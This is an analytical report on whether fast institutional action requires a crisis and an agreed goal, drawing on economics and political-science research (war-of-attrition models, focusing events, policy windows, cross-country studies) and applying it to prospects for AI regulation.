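# Does fast institutional action require a crisis and an agreed goal?

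## What does the claim say, and how could it be wrong?

The crisis hypothesis is the claim that governments and other institutions make major or fast changes only, or at least far more often, after things have become very bad. Economists have debated it for decades. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken it up, because many of them foresee serious danger from AI and see few binding rules to prevent it.

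The 2008 financial crisis is a standard but awkward example. The investment bank Lehman Brothers declared bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, according to a chronology by the German broadcaster DW. Eighteen days later, on 3 October, President George W. Bush signed the law that let the US Treasury buy troubled assets from financial institutions, as recorded in The American Presidency Project's *President Bush Signs H.R. 1424 Into Law* (2008). The House of Representatives had first voted the law down, and a client note from the law firm Davis Polk, *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), describes the record one-day points fall in share prices that came shortly afterwards. President Barack Obama did not sign the Dodd-Frank Act, which was meant to prevent another such crisis, until 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. Federal agencies were still turning its broad directions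 into enforceable rules in November 2013, according to Goodwin's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010*. Lehman's failure came before both laws, so it alone cannot explain why the second took so much longer.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known wording comes from the free-market economist Milton Friedman, in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*: "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change." *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), a post on an economic sociology website, reproduces the whole passage. Friedman added that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around", and that the job of thinkers like Friedman was to keep alternatives available until their moment came. Some admirers think readers take the first sentence too literally. The economist Edward Lopez, whose lecture is the subject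 of Carolina Journal's *Video placing Milton Friedman's famous crisis comment in context*, holds that Friedman wanted to stress the need for strong policy ideas and did not think reform impossible without a crisis. The word "only" is hard to reconcile with that reading. The words "or perceived" soften the claim more, since people can perceive a crisis before anyone has been hurt.

Many others shared Friedman's view. In *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, a survey of research on why governments change their economic policies, the economist Dani Rodrik (1996) judged that if one theme ran through that literature, it was that crisis instigates reform. One contributor to the literature, Guillermo de la Dehesa, wrote of a "golden rule" of recent Spanish economic history, that the necessary adjustments came only once currency reserves had run low enough or the external deficit had grown large.

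The claim has become common in the AI debate in 2026. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), an article from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only when the consequences of inaction grow too serious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one leading AI company had privately described a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, gives more of the executive's reasoning, which was that governments would otherwise stay out and a larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow. This second-hand report of one unnamed person's view is evidence of what some in the industry expect, but it tells us little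 about how governments behave. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, made a milder prediction, reported by Landymore (2026) in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, that an AI-driven attack on energy systems "may be enough to make people really pay attention", though attention alone would not amount to regulation.

### Terms

These statements use "crisis" loosely, so testing them requires a narrower term. This report uses "acute shock" to mean a sudden, visible event that many people recognise as serious at the same time, whether or not it causes deaths or losses. Lehman's bankruptcy was an acute shock. Economists would also call five years of rising inflation a crisis, though it isn't an acute shock, so much of the economic research is about how bad things got and only indirectly about how suddenly they got bad.

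An agreed objective is a goal that the main parties accept and whose achievement outsiders can check, such as delivering a set number of vaccine doses by a set date. "A safer financial system" might not qualify even if everyone accepted it, because outsiders must be able to check whether it has been achieved.

Crisis speed means deciding and delivering in days to months what would normally take the same institution years. A company that ships a product every quarter is therefore not moving at crisis speed when it ships another. If a president signs a law within weeks but agencies then need four years to apply it, only the decision happened at crisis speed.

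Whether change happens and how quickly it happens are separate outcomes, but writers on crises often confuse the two. Dodd-Frank, for example, supports the idea that disasters lead to major reform, but it is poor evidence that they lead to fast reform.

### Four versions of the claim

The strictest version of the claim is that no institution reaches crisis speed without an acute shock. One clear case of a major change made at that speed without a shock would refute it. There are already counterexamples to the broader claim that economic reform at any speed requires a crisis. Rodrik cites a 1994 volume of case studies in which the economist John Williamson and the political scientist Stephan Haggard named Australia, Colombia and Portugal as countries that reformed without one.

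On a second version of the claim, a shock is enough to produce fast action. Few people defend this outright, but it underlies remarks such as the one Russell passed on, that a disaster "would get governments to regulate". Any shock that many people recognised as serious but that led to no fast action refutes it. The debt crisis that hit much of the developing world in the 1980s is also evidence against it, if a slow-building crisis counts as a shock. According to Rodrik, governments typically responded at first by tightening their existing restrictions, and market reforms came only after a delay that varied by country. Even Chile, which had opened its economy in the 1970s, began by raising its import tariff.

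The third version is about odds. A shock makes crisis speed more likely, which one can write as

P(fast | shock) > P(fast | no shock).

No single case, in either direction, refutes this version of the claim. It would be refuted if a comparison of every shock of a certain size with comparable periods without one showed that fast action was just as common in the quiet periods. Chatham House relies on this version when it writes that international regimes have "rarely" emerged from foresight alone, though the "may only" in its conclusion sounds more like the first version.

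In the last version, institutions need an agreed goal as well as a shock to act at crisis speed. Fast action with one of them missing would refute it. Slow action with both present would not refute it, but would show that the two together are not always enough. This version could explain the difference between the two laws of 2008 and 2010, since stopping a collapse within days is a narrower aim than redesigning financial regulation.

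If a shock is necessary, people who want fast AI rules can do little before one except prepare. If a shock only improves the odds, working for rules now may still be worthwhile. If an agreed goal matters as much as the shock, governments that lack one may spend years drafting rules after a disaster.

### Tautology, and the excuse that always works

Rodrik doubted that the hypothesis, as economists used it, was very informative. Reform becomes an issue only when people think current policy is failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of policy failure, so he found reform following crisis "no more surprising than smoke following fire". Part of the association therefore holds by definition. This objection is stronger against claims about whether change happens than against claims about its speed, because nothing in the meaning of "policy failure" implies a quick response.

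Rodrik's other complaint was that the hypothesis is almost impossible to falsify. When a country in crisis fails to reform, defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the crisis was not yet severe enough. Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, who was briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, gave this explanation for President José Sarney's refusal to back a fiscal package. Rodrik allowed that this might be true, but said it doesn't help explain or predict reform.

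Australia can be read as evidence both against the crisis hypothesis and for it. Williamson and Haggard counted it as a country that reformed without a crisis. In the same volume, the economist Max Corden noted that Australia had reformed less dramatically than New Zealand and explained the difference by saying that things "never got so bad" in Australia, which supports the hypothesis.

There is also no obvious level at which a crisis becomes severe enough to prompt action. Rodrik lists the annual inflation rates that six countries had reached before they stabilised their economies: 16 per cent in India, 159 in Mexico, 1,344 in Argentina, 2,103 in Brazil, 12,378 in Peru and 23,455 in Bolivia. India's trouble in 1991 was mainly a foreign payments problem, so inflation understates it, but among the other five the highest rate is still almost 150 times the lowest. Rodrik thought the real puzzle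 was why South Korea's politicians would change course at the slightest hint of a crisis, while Brazil's went to the brink of hyperinflation several times first.

Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, answered by restating the hypothesis so that it could fail. They proposed that very bad times should produce more reform than moderately bad times. Since both groups of countries are in trouble, the smoke-and-fire point cannot by itself explain a difference between them. Severity is also measured by a number, such as the inflation rate, so nobody can decide after the fact that a crisis was too mild to count. The prediction is surprising too, because one would ordinarily expect the worst-off countries to stay worst off, but here they should later overtake the middling ones. Easterly and Drazen found that pattern for two of the five measures of crisis they tried.

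The restatement tests only the third version of the claim, the one about odds, and only among countries already doing badly. It leaves out countries that reform in good times, so it cannot show that a crisis is necessary. It also uses better performance afterwards as a proxy for reform, and it does not measure how fast anyone acted.

### What a list of fast projects leaves out

Much popular argument about speed rests on famous examples. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, keeps a well-known list of them online. Kelly Johnson's team designed and delivered the P-80, the first jet fighter used by the US Air Force, in 143 days. Bechtel received a telegram from the US Maritime Commission on 2 March 1942, picked a site for a new shipyard at Sausalito in California the next day, and presented a proposal to officials in Washington on 9 March. Several entries date from the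 Second World War, so a reader could easily conclude that emergencies make people fast.

Collison offers the list as examples of ambitious things that people did quickly. One good example is enough to show that speed is possible, but the list cannot show what causes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a list held 20 fast projects and that 15 of them followed a shock. That would not show that shocks cause speed, because the hypothesis concerns the share of shocks that led to something fast, and 15 in 20 is the share of fast projects that followed a shock. If 300 comparable shocks occurred over the same years, only 15 of them, or 5 per cent, led to a fast project. If 100 comparable efforts began in quiet times and 5 of them were fast, that rate is also 5 per cent, and the shocks made no difference.

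The list leaves out the 285 shocks that led nowhere. It probably also misses some quiet successes, because people remember a wartime shipyard better than an office that did its work early, and when officials deal with a hazard in time, there is no disaster from which to measure how fast they acted. Both omissions make the crisis hypothesis look stronger. The list also leaves out ordinary slowness in ordinary times, which is most of what governments do, and that omission makes the hypothesis look weaker.

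Collison includes one slow case for contrast. San Francisco proposed a bus lane on Van Ness Avenue in 2001 and later delayed its opening to 2020, at a cost of about $60,000 a metre, against $793 a metre (in 2019 dollars) for the wartime Alaska Highway. But a road across remote tundra and a bus lane through a dense city differ in much more than the presence of a war.

Chatham House's argument has the same weakness. Its two historical cases, Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, are both shocks that did lead to new regimes, for nuclear safety and bank regulation. Chatham House does concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance, only governance "of some kind".

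### Sorting cases by shock and objective

A fairer method starts from the conditions and then looks at the speed. The two conditions give four combinations:

| | Agreed objective | No agreed objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Acute shock** | Sausalito shipyard, 1942: from telegram to proposal in seven days | Dodd-Frank Act: 22 months to signature, rules still unfinished after five years |
| **No acute shock** | BankAmericard, the later Visa card: launched within 90 days | Binding global rules on frontier AI: none as of March 2026 |

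The shipyard came three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and it produced ships, which are easy to count. Dodd-Frank also followed a shock, the financial crisis, but it had no single goal. Its provisions run from mortgage lending to shareholder voting, and few Republicans in Congress supported it. Goodwin recounts that some members blamed the crisis on lax lending, others on opaque securities or deregulation, and many on all three.

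BankAmericard is a counterexample to the claim that fast action requires both a crisis and an agreed goal. According to Collison, Dee Hock had 90 days to launch the card from scratch and signed up more than 100,000 customers in that time, with no crisis. It is a weak counterexample for governments, because a legislature, unlike a business, cannot set a goal by instruction. The table's four cases were also hand-picked, so they have the selection problem just described, and the table is useful only for organizing evidence found elsewhere.

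In March 2026, Chatham House placed AI in the remaining cell, which has neither a crisis nor an agreed goal. Most existing efforts were limited to transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Chatham House expects a shock to break the deadlock, and suggests cascading AI failures that freeze financial markets, or autonomous weapons that cross a red line and force a deadly response. That shock would move AI only into Dodd-Frank's cell, which has a crisis but no agreed goal. To reach the shipyard's cell, Washington, Beijing and the leading companies would also have to accept the same goal. Chatham House attributes the deadlock to countries chasing growth, which will not tolerate regulatory friction, and to rivals that cannot trust each other to hold back on military uses.

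## Why would a crisis make institutions faster?

A shock that comes before a fast decision may have sped it up in several ways. It may have made officials look at a problem they had been ignoring, or given supporters of a ready-made proposal a chance to get it adopted. It may also have made delay worse for the people blocking a deal, or reduced the number of people who could block one. Each of these mechanisms can also operate without a disaster. Political scientists and economists have mostly studied them in separate literatures.

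### Attention

Most government policy changes little from year to year, and then some of it changes a great deal at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this pattern, which they call punctuated equilibrium, in a 1993 book. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) traces it to the limits of attention. A president or a legislature can consider only a few issues at a time, so the rest go to "policy subsystems", communities of specialist officials, legislators and interest groups that handle thousands of issues at the same time. Specialists working out of public view tend to bargain over small adjustments. Sometimes a single interest controls a subsystem, as in American civilian nuclear power while the public associated the technology with progress and technical expertise.

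Policy changes sharply when an issue moves beyond its specialists to the president or Congress. The newcomers usually want change, and attention to the issue attracts more attention. In the late 1960s, as crime rose and riots broke out in many American cities, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all increased together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not tell whether coverage, concern or hearings had driven the other two. Afterwards the three stopped moving together, and crime policy went back to the specialists.

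While top officials are not paying attention to an issue, conditions change but policy does not, so the eventual correction has to be large. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) add in *The Politics of Attention* that the size of the response does not track the severity of the problem. The same warning may prompt action when the agenda is fairly empty but not when it is crowded. If that is right, a crisis speeds up action on its own issue partly at the expense of others, and a government busy with a war or a financial crash may be slower than usual on everything else. Officials can also overreact to a vague signal, as Jones and Baumgartner say the Bush administration did when it attacked Iraq over alleged weapons of mass destruction.

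Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, where adding one grain at a time can cause a landslide. Minor events that add up over years can therefore have the same effect as one large shock. But attention only gets an issue considered, and opponents often weaken a reform at the decision stage.

### Events that everyone sees at once

The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy, coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. It referred to the push that a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience can give to a neglected problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it, and in *After Disaster* applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under Birkland's definition, reproduced in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the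 event must be sudden and fairly rare, affect an identifiable place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public "virtually simultaneously". It must also do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will draw.

The fact that everyone learns of a crisis at once probably matters as much as the harm it does. When a problem emerges slowly, specialists hear of it first and can settle among themselves how to describe it. They lose that head start if everyone finds out on the same day. Birkland's 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes the aftermath as a contest over time. People who want change rush to present the event as proof of policy failure and attach their own proposal to it, because they know interest will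 soon fade. Their opponents try to slow things down until people are less alarmed and start discussing costs.

The urgency a crisis creates does not always produce a decision. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings draw great attention but seldom change policy, which DeLeo and colleagues attribute to rival advocates filling the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Birkland's early work assumed that an event would teach people what the "real" problem was. Birkland now considers that view incomplete, because a large event becomes a symbol that each side interprets to suit its aims. After a crisis, everyone can therefore agree that something is wrong and still disagree as much as before about the goal.

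Suddenness is also a matter of degree. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not fit Birkland's definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm spread over many months and places. The pandemic still strongly affected what Congress and the press discussed. The 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic also built up over months, but quickly enough to have much the same effect as a sudden disaster.

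### Open windows and ready proposals

Kingdon's wider theory helps explain why one event leads to a law and a similar one does not. It describes three largely independent "streams" in policymaking. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem through statistics, feedback on existing programmes or a focusing event. In the policy stream, experts and advocates develop proposals and drop the impractical ones. The politics stream consists of elections, party strength, interest-group pressure and what officials take to be the national mood.

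In an invented case, a bridge collapses after years in which no minister would fund engineers' plan for better inspections. The collapse turns inspection into a problem that ministers must answer for, and the governing party happens to have money to spend and few opponents on the subject. The three streams are now in place and a policy window is open, but somebody still has to connect them. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and resources in promoting a proposal. Here it might be an engineer who persuades ministers that the old plan would solve the new problem. The government may then adopt in three weeks what took the engineers ten years to prepare. Without a plan, ministers would have to commission one, and they might have moved on by the time it was ready.

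Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can develop a solution, so advocates may need to have one ready beforehand, and most windows of opportunity close unused. Friedman's remark about "the ideas that are lying around" fits this account. Measuring the speed of a crisis response from the day of the shock leaves out the years of preparation that made that speed possible.

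A change of government can open a window for new policy without any crisis. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that separates getting a proposal onto the agenda from getting it adopted. An "agenda window" opens when a problem is matched with a proposal. In a separate "decision window", coalition-builders try to get the proposal adopted, and their success depends partly on party numbers and veto powers. A shock may open the agenda window without making adoption any easier. Signé also describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress's agenda when people discussed the economics of AI, but not when they discussed the ethics. Public alarm about AI may therefore influence legislators only when it takes certain forms.

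The streams framework is easier to use for describing past events than for testing predictions. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers apply it loosely and define its terms differently. Observers can recognise a policy window more easily after a law has passed, and Rodrik found the same weakness in economists' use of "crisis".

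### Waiting for the other side to pay

A lack of attention cannot explain why a government that fully understands its problem still does nothing. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why countries let deficits and inflation run on for years when everybody agrees that they must end. They argued that the parties disagree about who should pay for the reform. Each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way, while the damage grows. Economists call this a war of attrition, after a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one drops out. Alesina and Drazen found it unconvincing that governments irrationally wait until things get really bad, since people can see the deterioration coming.

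France in the 1920s is their textbook example. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fall mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted a levy on wealth. The deadlock lasted eighteen months, while inflation rose sharply and capital left the country. Raymond Poincaré finally stabilised the budget in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled his failed one of 1924. By 1926 the political right had consolidated its power.

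In Alesina and Drazen's model, a government that has lost revenue covers the gap with borrowing and inflation until two groups agree on new taxes. The group that concedes first pays a share α of those taxes, where α is more than half, and the other pays 1 − α. Each group knows how much inflation hurts it, but knows only the probabilities of how much it hurts its rival. At every moment, each group compares what it would lose by waiting a little longer with the chance that its rival concedes in that time, multiplied by what it would gain from the concession. The group that suffers more concedes sooner. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that its rival is not among the worst sufferers and becomes less hopeful of a quick win, until one decides that waiting is no longer worthwhile, so reform can come without any visible change in circumstances.

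A simpler game shows how the cost of delay affects its length. Two parties both need a reform, and each loses c for every month without it. Whichever gives in first ends up V worse off than the other. Both know these numbers. Suppose that one party expects the other to give in at a rate of λ a month, so that the chance of its doing so in a short time dt is λ dt. Waiting through that time costs c dt and brings an expected gain of λV dt. If the cost were larger, the party would give in at once, and if the gain were larger, it would hold on. It is willing to do either only when the two are equal, which gives

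λ = c/V.

In the balanced outcome, each party gives in at that rate. There are two of them, so the first concession comes at a rate of 2c/V, and the expected delay is

V/(2c).

| Cost of delay to each party, c (per month) | Extra loss for giving in first, V | Rate at which each gives in, c/V (per month) | Expected delay, V/(2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 10 months |
| 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 months |
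| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 5 months |

A crisis that raises the monthly cost from 1 to 5 cuts the average delay from ten months to two. The chance that the parties are still deadlocked after ten months falls from 37 per cent to below 1 per cent.

Each party's expected total loss from the dispute is the same in a crisis, though. Each loses c a month for an average of V/(2c) months, for a total of V/2, which is 10 whether c is 1 or 5. Drazen and Grilli (1990), in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, reached a more hopeful result with a fuller model, in which a period of very high inflation can leave people better off because it ends the conflict and lets reform begin. In their model, indexation, which adjusts payments automatically so that inflation hurts less, delays reform without changing expected welfare.

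The two-party game simplifies Alesina and Drazen's model. In their model, delay arises because the groups don't know each other's costs. If they did, the one that suffered more would give in immediately. In the simple game the costs are equal and known, and delay arises because neither party can predict when the other will give in. The game also has other solutions, in which one party gives in at the start. It is a poor guide to crises that hurt one party more, because each party's rate of giving in depends on the other's cost. A crisis that hurt only one party would therefore, implausibly, make the other give in sooner. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) gives a more plausible account, in which a crisis is more likely to hasten reform when it weakens one group in particular, which then recognises its position and concedes. In both the game and the original model,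 delay shrinks when waiting hurts everyone more, and grows when the loser's burden is heavier relative to the winner's.

### Fewer people who can say no

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal can stop or delay a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure needs the consent of five bodies in turn, and that each takes two months and has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing. The measure takes ten months and has a 33 per cent chance of passing. If only two bodies have to agree, it takes four months and has a 64 per cent chance.

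In an emergency, a legislature may hand its powers to the government. Germany ended its great inflation in November 1923 after a new Enabling Act let Gustav Stresemann's government bypass the deadlocked parliament and adopt fiscal measures by decree. Or a legislature may keep its power to block a measure but find it too damaging to use. The US House of Representatives could still have rejected the 2008 bank rescue, but it gave way within days of the fall in share prices.

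Alesina and colleagues fit this into the war of attrition model by counting the effort of blocking reform, such as lobbying and strikes, as a cost of delay. Where a strong executive makes blocking very hard, opponents give up early. If one group controls policy outright, it can impose its own reform almost at once. After the First World War, Britain, France, Germany and Italy all had large deficits. The Conservatives dominated British politics, and Britain stabilised quickly, on terms that favoured Conservative voters. The comparison suggests that concentrated authority can make a country act faster than others with similar problems. It is weaker evidence that emergencies concentrate authority, and Germany in 1923 is a better example of that.

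Faster action may hurt the people who lose their veto. Poincaré's 1926 programme raised indirect taxes and cut tax rates for the richest. Alesina and colleagues caution that quick stabilisation is only one desirable quality in a government, alongside fairness and checks and balances. Rushed decisions can also last. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that institutions reformers create during a burst of attention often stay in place long after the public has lost interest.

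### Raising the cost of delay without a disaster

All of these mechanisms can work without anyone dying. In the war of attrition, the timing of a reform depends on how much delay hurts the parties who can block it. A terrible event may leave that harm almost unchanged if the victims have no veto and nobody punishes those who do. France ran large deficits during the depression of the 1930s, but prices were falling instead of soaring, and its parties were still deadlocked when the Second World War broke out. Alesina and Drazen suggest that no group had found the fiscal crisis painful enough to concede.

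A credible forecast can raise the expected loss from delay before any harm occurs. Suppose the two parties in the game believe that each month without reform carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would inflict a loss of 200 on each of them. Each party's expected monthly loss then rises by 4, from 1 to 5, and the expected delay falls from ten months to two, as it did in the crisis. This happens only if the parties that can block reform believe the forecast and expect to bear the loss themselves. A warning of harm to other people, or harm decades away, adds much less to their expected loss.

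A deadline can lead some groups to settle later. Alesina and Drazen consider a government that will impose a very painful solution on everyone if the groups have not settled by a certain date. The threat limits the delay, but some groups that would have given in shortly before the date now hold out until it arrives, because they then have an even chance of escaping the larger share of the burden. Elections can similarly give both sides reason to hold out in case the vote strengthens them, and the loser may concede soon afterwards.

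A rival raises the cost of delay when the decision is about keeping up, since a party loses ground each month it hesitates. When the decision is about holding back, a rival may instead raise V, because whoever shows restraint first expects to fall behind. Competition between Washington and Beijing could therefore speed up the building of AI systems and slow down agreement on limiting them. This fits Chatham House's view that mistrust is partly to blame for the present deadlock.

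Compensation lowers V directly. If the winner agrees to pay the loser 5, the loser is 5 better off and the winner 5 worse off, so the gap between them falls from 20 to 10 and the expected delay from ten months to five. A payment of 10 closes the gap, and neither party has a reason to wait. The same is true in Alesina and Drazen's model when the groups split the tax burden equally. But the money has to depend on a settlement. Alesina and colleagues warn that international loans without firm conditions may postpone reform, because they make it easier for a government to keep borrowing.

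## Do crises make institutions change more? The statistical evidence

If a crisis makes delay more harmful, countries in severe crises should change their policies more than countries in mild ones. Economists and political scientists have tested versions of that prediction on inflation, bank failures, floods and mass shootings. It holds for a few kinds of crisis and fails for most. But nearly all of these researchers measured how much changed over several years, which is a poor measure of how quickly anyone acted.

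### Does a worse crisis bring more change?

Easterly and Drazen use the term "crossover" for cases where the worst-off countries later overtake the middling ones. They looked for it by comparing the same indicator in an earlier and a later period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries with 40 per cent inflation still average 35 per cent some years later, while countries that had 1,000 per cent now average 12. Under the crisis hypothesis, this happens because people facing 1,000 per cent inflation accepted a cure that people facing 40 per cent were still fighting over. The tendency of extreme values to drift back towards the average could not explain the swap, since it would only bring the two groups closer together.

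Easterly and Drazen found a crossover for inflation and for the black-market premium, the gap between the official price of foreign currency and its price on the street. They found none for budget deficits, external deficits or negative growth. They suggested that this was because people agree more easily on a cure for some problems than for others. A government can end extreme inflation by ceasing to print money to pay its bills, and it can close a black-market premium by letting the official exchange rate move, but nobody has a comparable remedy for negative growth. The explanation works less well for budget deficits, because everyone knows how to close one and the disagreement is about who pays. Some extreme inflations may also have ended partly because people stopped using the currency, which could produce a crossover without much of a political decision.

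The evidence most favourable to the hypothesis comes from the former communist countries. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis*, Fidrmuc and Tichit (2012) followed 29 of them from 1990 to 2008. Output fell by as much as two-thirds in Moldova and Tajikistan and by three-quarters in Georgia, while Poland and the Czech Republic had fairly mild recessions. Fidrmuc and Tichit measured the depth of a crisis by how far output had fallen since 1989. They measured the speed of reform by the yearly change in the average of eight scores that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development gives each country. The scores run from 1 for an unreformed planned economy to 4.33 for a liberal market economy.

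Fidrmuc and Tichit found that countries whose output had fallen further went on to reform faster, even after allowing for income, inflation, democracy, war and the amount of reform already done. The link was strongest for freeing prices, opening foreign trade and selling small state firms. But deeper crises were associated with slower democratisation, at least until the fall in output passed about 40 per cent.

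These countries are an unusual sample. They all began with planned economies and nearly all set out towards markets at about the same time, so a recession could affect the pace of change without having to settle its direction. The move to markets also helped cause the recessions, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. But Fidrmuc and Tichit cite similar evidence from a 2003 study by Hans Pitlik and Steffen Wirth, which found that deep crises of growth or inflation led to more economic reform and that moderate crises did little.

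Studying natural disasters avoids the problem of reforms causing the crisis, since policy changes don't cause earthquakes. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) measured policy using the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan adopted in 2005 to reduce disaster losses. Governments scored their own progress under the plan from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The researchers compared the average scores of 85 countries in 2007–2011 with their scores in 2011–2015, and tested whether the change was related to the disasters of 2007–2011. They divided each country's recent disaster toll by its own long-run average, calculated from records of 10,976 events since 1970. A ratio above 1 meant that the country had suffered more than usual.

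Neither the number of disasters nor the deaths, economic losses or people affected predicted better policy. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and harder-hit countries tended to report less progress. About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement in policy. Swaziland reported the largest, 1.55 points, after a period in which disasters had affected fewer of its people than usual. Japan reported no change after the 2011 tsunami, while Chile, which had also suffered heavy losses, reported a gain of 0.85 points.

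No outside body verified these scores, but Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to inflate them, because neither money nor penalties depended on the result. The measure of severity may be the bigger weakness. Australia's score for deaths was among the highest, at 2.94 times its long-run average, yet Nohrstedt and colleagues put the number of deaths at 21. Few people would call that a national catastrophe, so the "severe" group mixes real disasters with moderately bad years.

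### Which way does policy move?

Economists who say that crises bring reform usually mean market reform. Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *Policies in Hard Times*, using 306 crises: banking collapses, government defaults at home or abroad, and years in which inflation reached 20 per cent. They measured reform with scores from 0 to 1 for liberalisation in seven areas, including trade, banking and the movement of capital, in 70 countries between 1973 and 2006. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how a country changed after a crisis with how other countries changed over the same years.

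In the five years beginning with the crisis year, liberalisation fell in three of the seven areas. The score for banking was 0.036 lower than it would otherwise have been, and the score for capital movements 0.050 lower, each a difference of 8 to 9 per cent of the average score. In democracies, Gokmen and colleagues found no significant effect in any area. They suggest that crises produced a stalemate there by bringing both political instability and loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which pushed in opposite directions. Autocracies closed their economies in four areas, where scores fell by 0.06 to 0.08. Protests, anti-market opinion and the chance of losing power all rose in autocracies after a crisis, and Gokmen and colleagues think that rulers were favouring established businesses in return for their loyalty.

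This is strong evidence against the idea that crises produce liberal reform, but weaker evidence against the idea that they produce change of any kind. A government that imposes controls to stop money from fleeing the country has made a major decision, perhaps overnight, yet in these data it counts as backsliding. The banking score fell by 0.031 in the crisis year itself, so some governments seem to have moved fast, away from liberal reform. The definition of a crisis is also very broad. The aftermath of a crisis covers 56 per cent of all observations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a rare and sudden shock.

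Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, used the same list of crises as Gokmen and colleagues and closely related IMF scores, so the two sets of results are not independent. But they also counted large policy changes in either direction. In an ordinary year, a country had roughly a 4 per cent chance of making one. Currency and inflation crises seemed to raise that chance considerably, but most of the estimates were too noisy to rule out an effect of zero. When policy changed, it usually moved by less than 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, adopting Basel I, the first international standard for bank capital, would add about 0.33 to a country's score for bank supervision.

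Cities respond to disasters in a similarly limited way. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Of these measures, 47 per cent dealt with the same type of hazard that had recently struck the region, such as flood defences after a flood, and only 17 per cent prepared for a different type. Cities in regions with more disasters took fewer measures against other types of hazard, even after the researchers allowed for city size and national politics. Deaths generally made no difference, and economic damage led to more measures against the same hazard only in countries with stable politics and merit-based administration. Large cities in stable countries did more whether or not disaster had struck.

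The sample excludes cities that reported no measures, and half of its cities are in high-income countries. Still, it is plausible that people who have just been hurt by something are more willing to fix it than to fix other problems, and this agrees with the results for inflation.

What counts as a fix can depend on who is in power. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, which found that whether a US state tightened or loosened its gun laws after a mass shooting tended to depend on which party was in control. Counting only new restrictions would miss any loosening.

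### What a crisis does to the people who must agree

In the days after a shock, opponents may decide that the consequences of a veto are too serious, as members of the US House did in 2008. Over the following years, blocking action seems to become easier. Mian and colleagues compared the five years before a financial crisis with the five years after it. Following a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points, from an average of 56 per cent, and the opposition's share rose by 8 points. Both shifts occurred whether or not the government had been in power when the crisis began, so they can't be explained only by voters punishing the government they held responsible. Legislatures also split into more parties.

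Voters also became more polarized. In surveys covering about 250,000 interviews in 60 countries, the share of people placing themselves in the political centre fell after three of the four types of crisis that Mian and colleagues examined. They suggest that part of this happens because the interests of lenders and borrowers diverge. In good times a lender can afford to forgive a bad debt, but in a crisis the lender needs the money just when the borrower cannot pay.

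In the war of attrition model, a financial crisis makes delay more harmful but also raises what each side stands to lose by conceding, and which effect is larger will vary. Mian and colleagues found that governments with weaker majorities made fewer large reforms after crises, but they describe the evidence on gridlock as "less clear-cut" than the evidence on polarisation. Gokmen and colleagues cite a study of American history by Nolan McCarty and others, which concluded that legislation after financial crises has typically been "limited and delayed".

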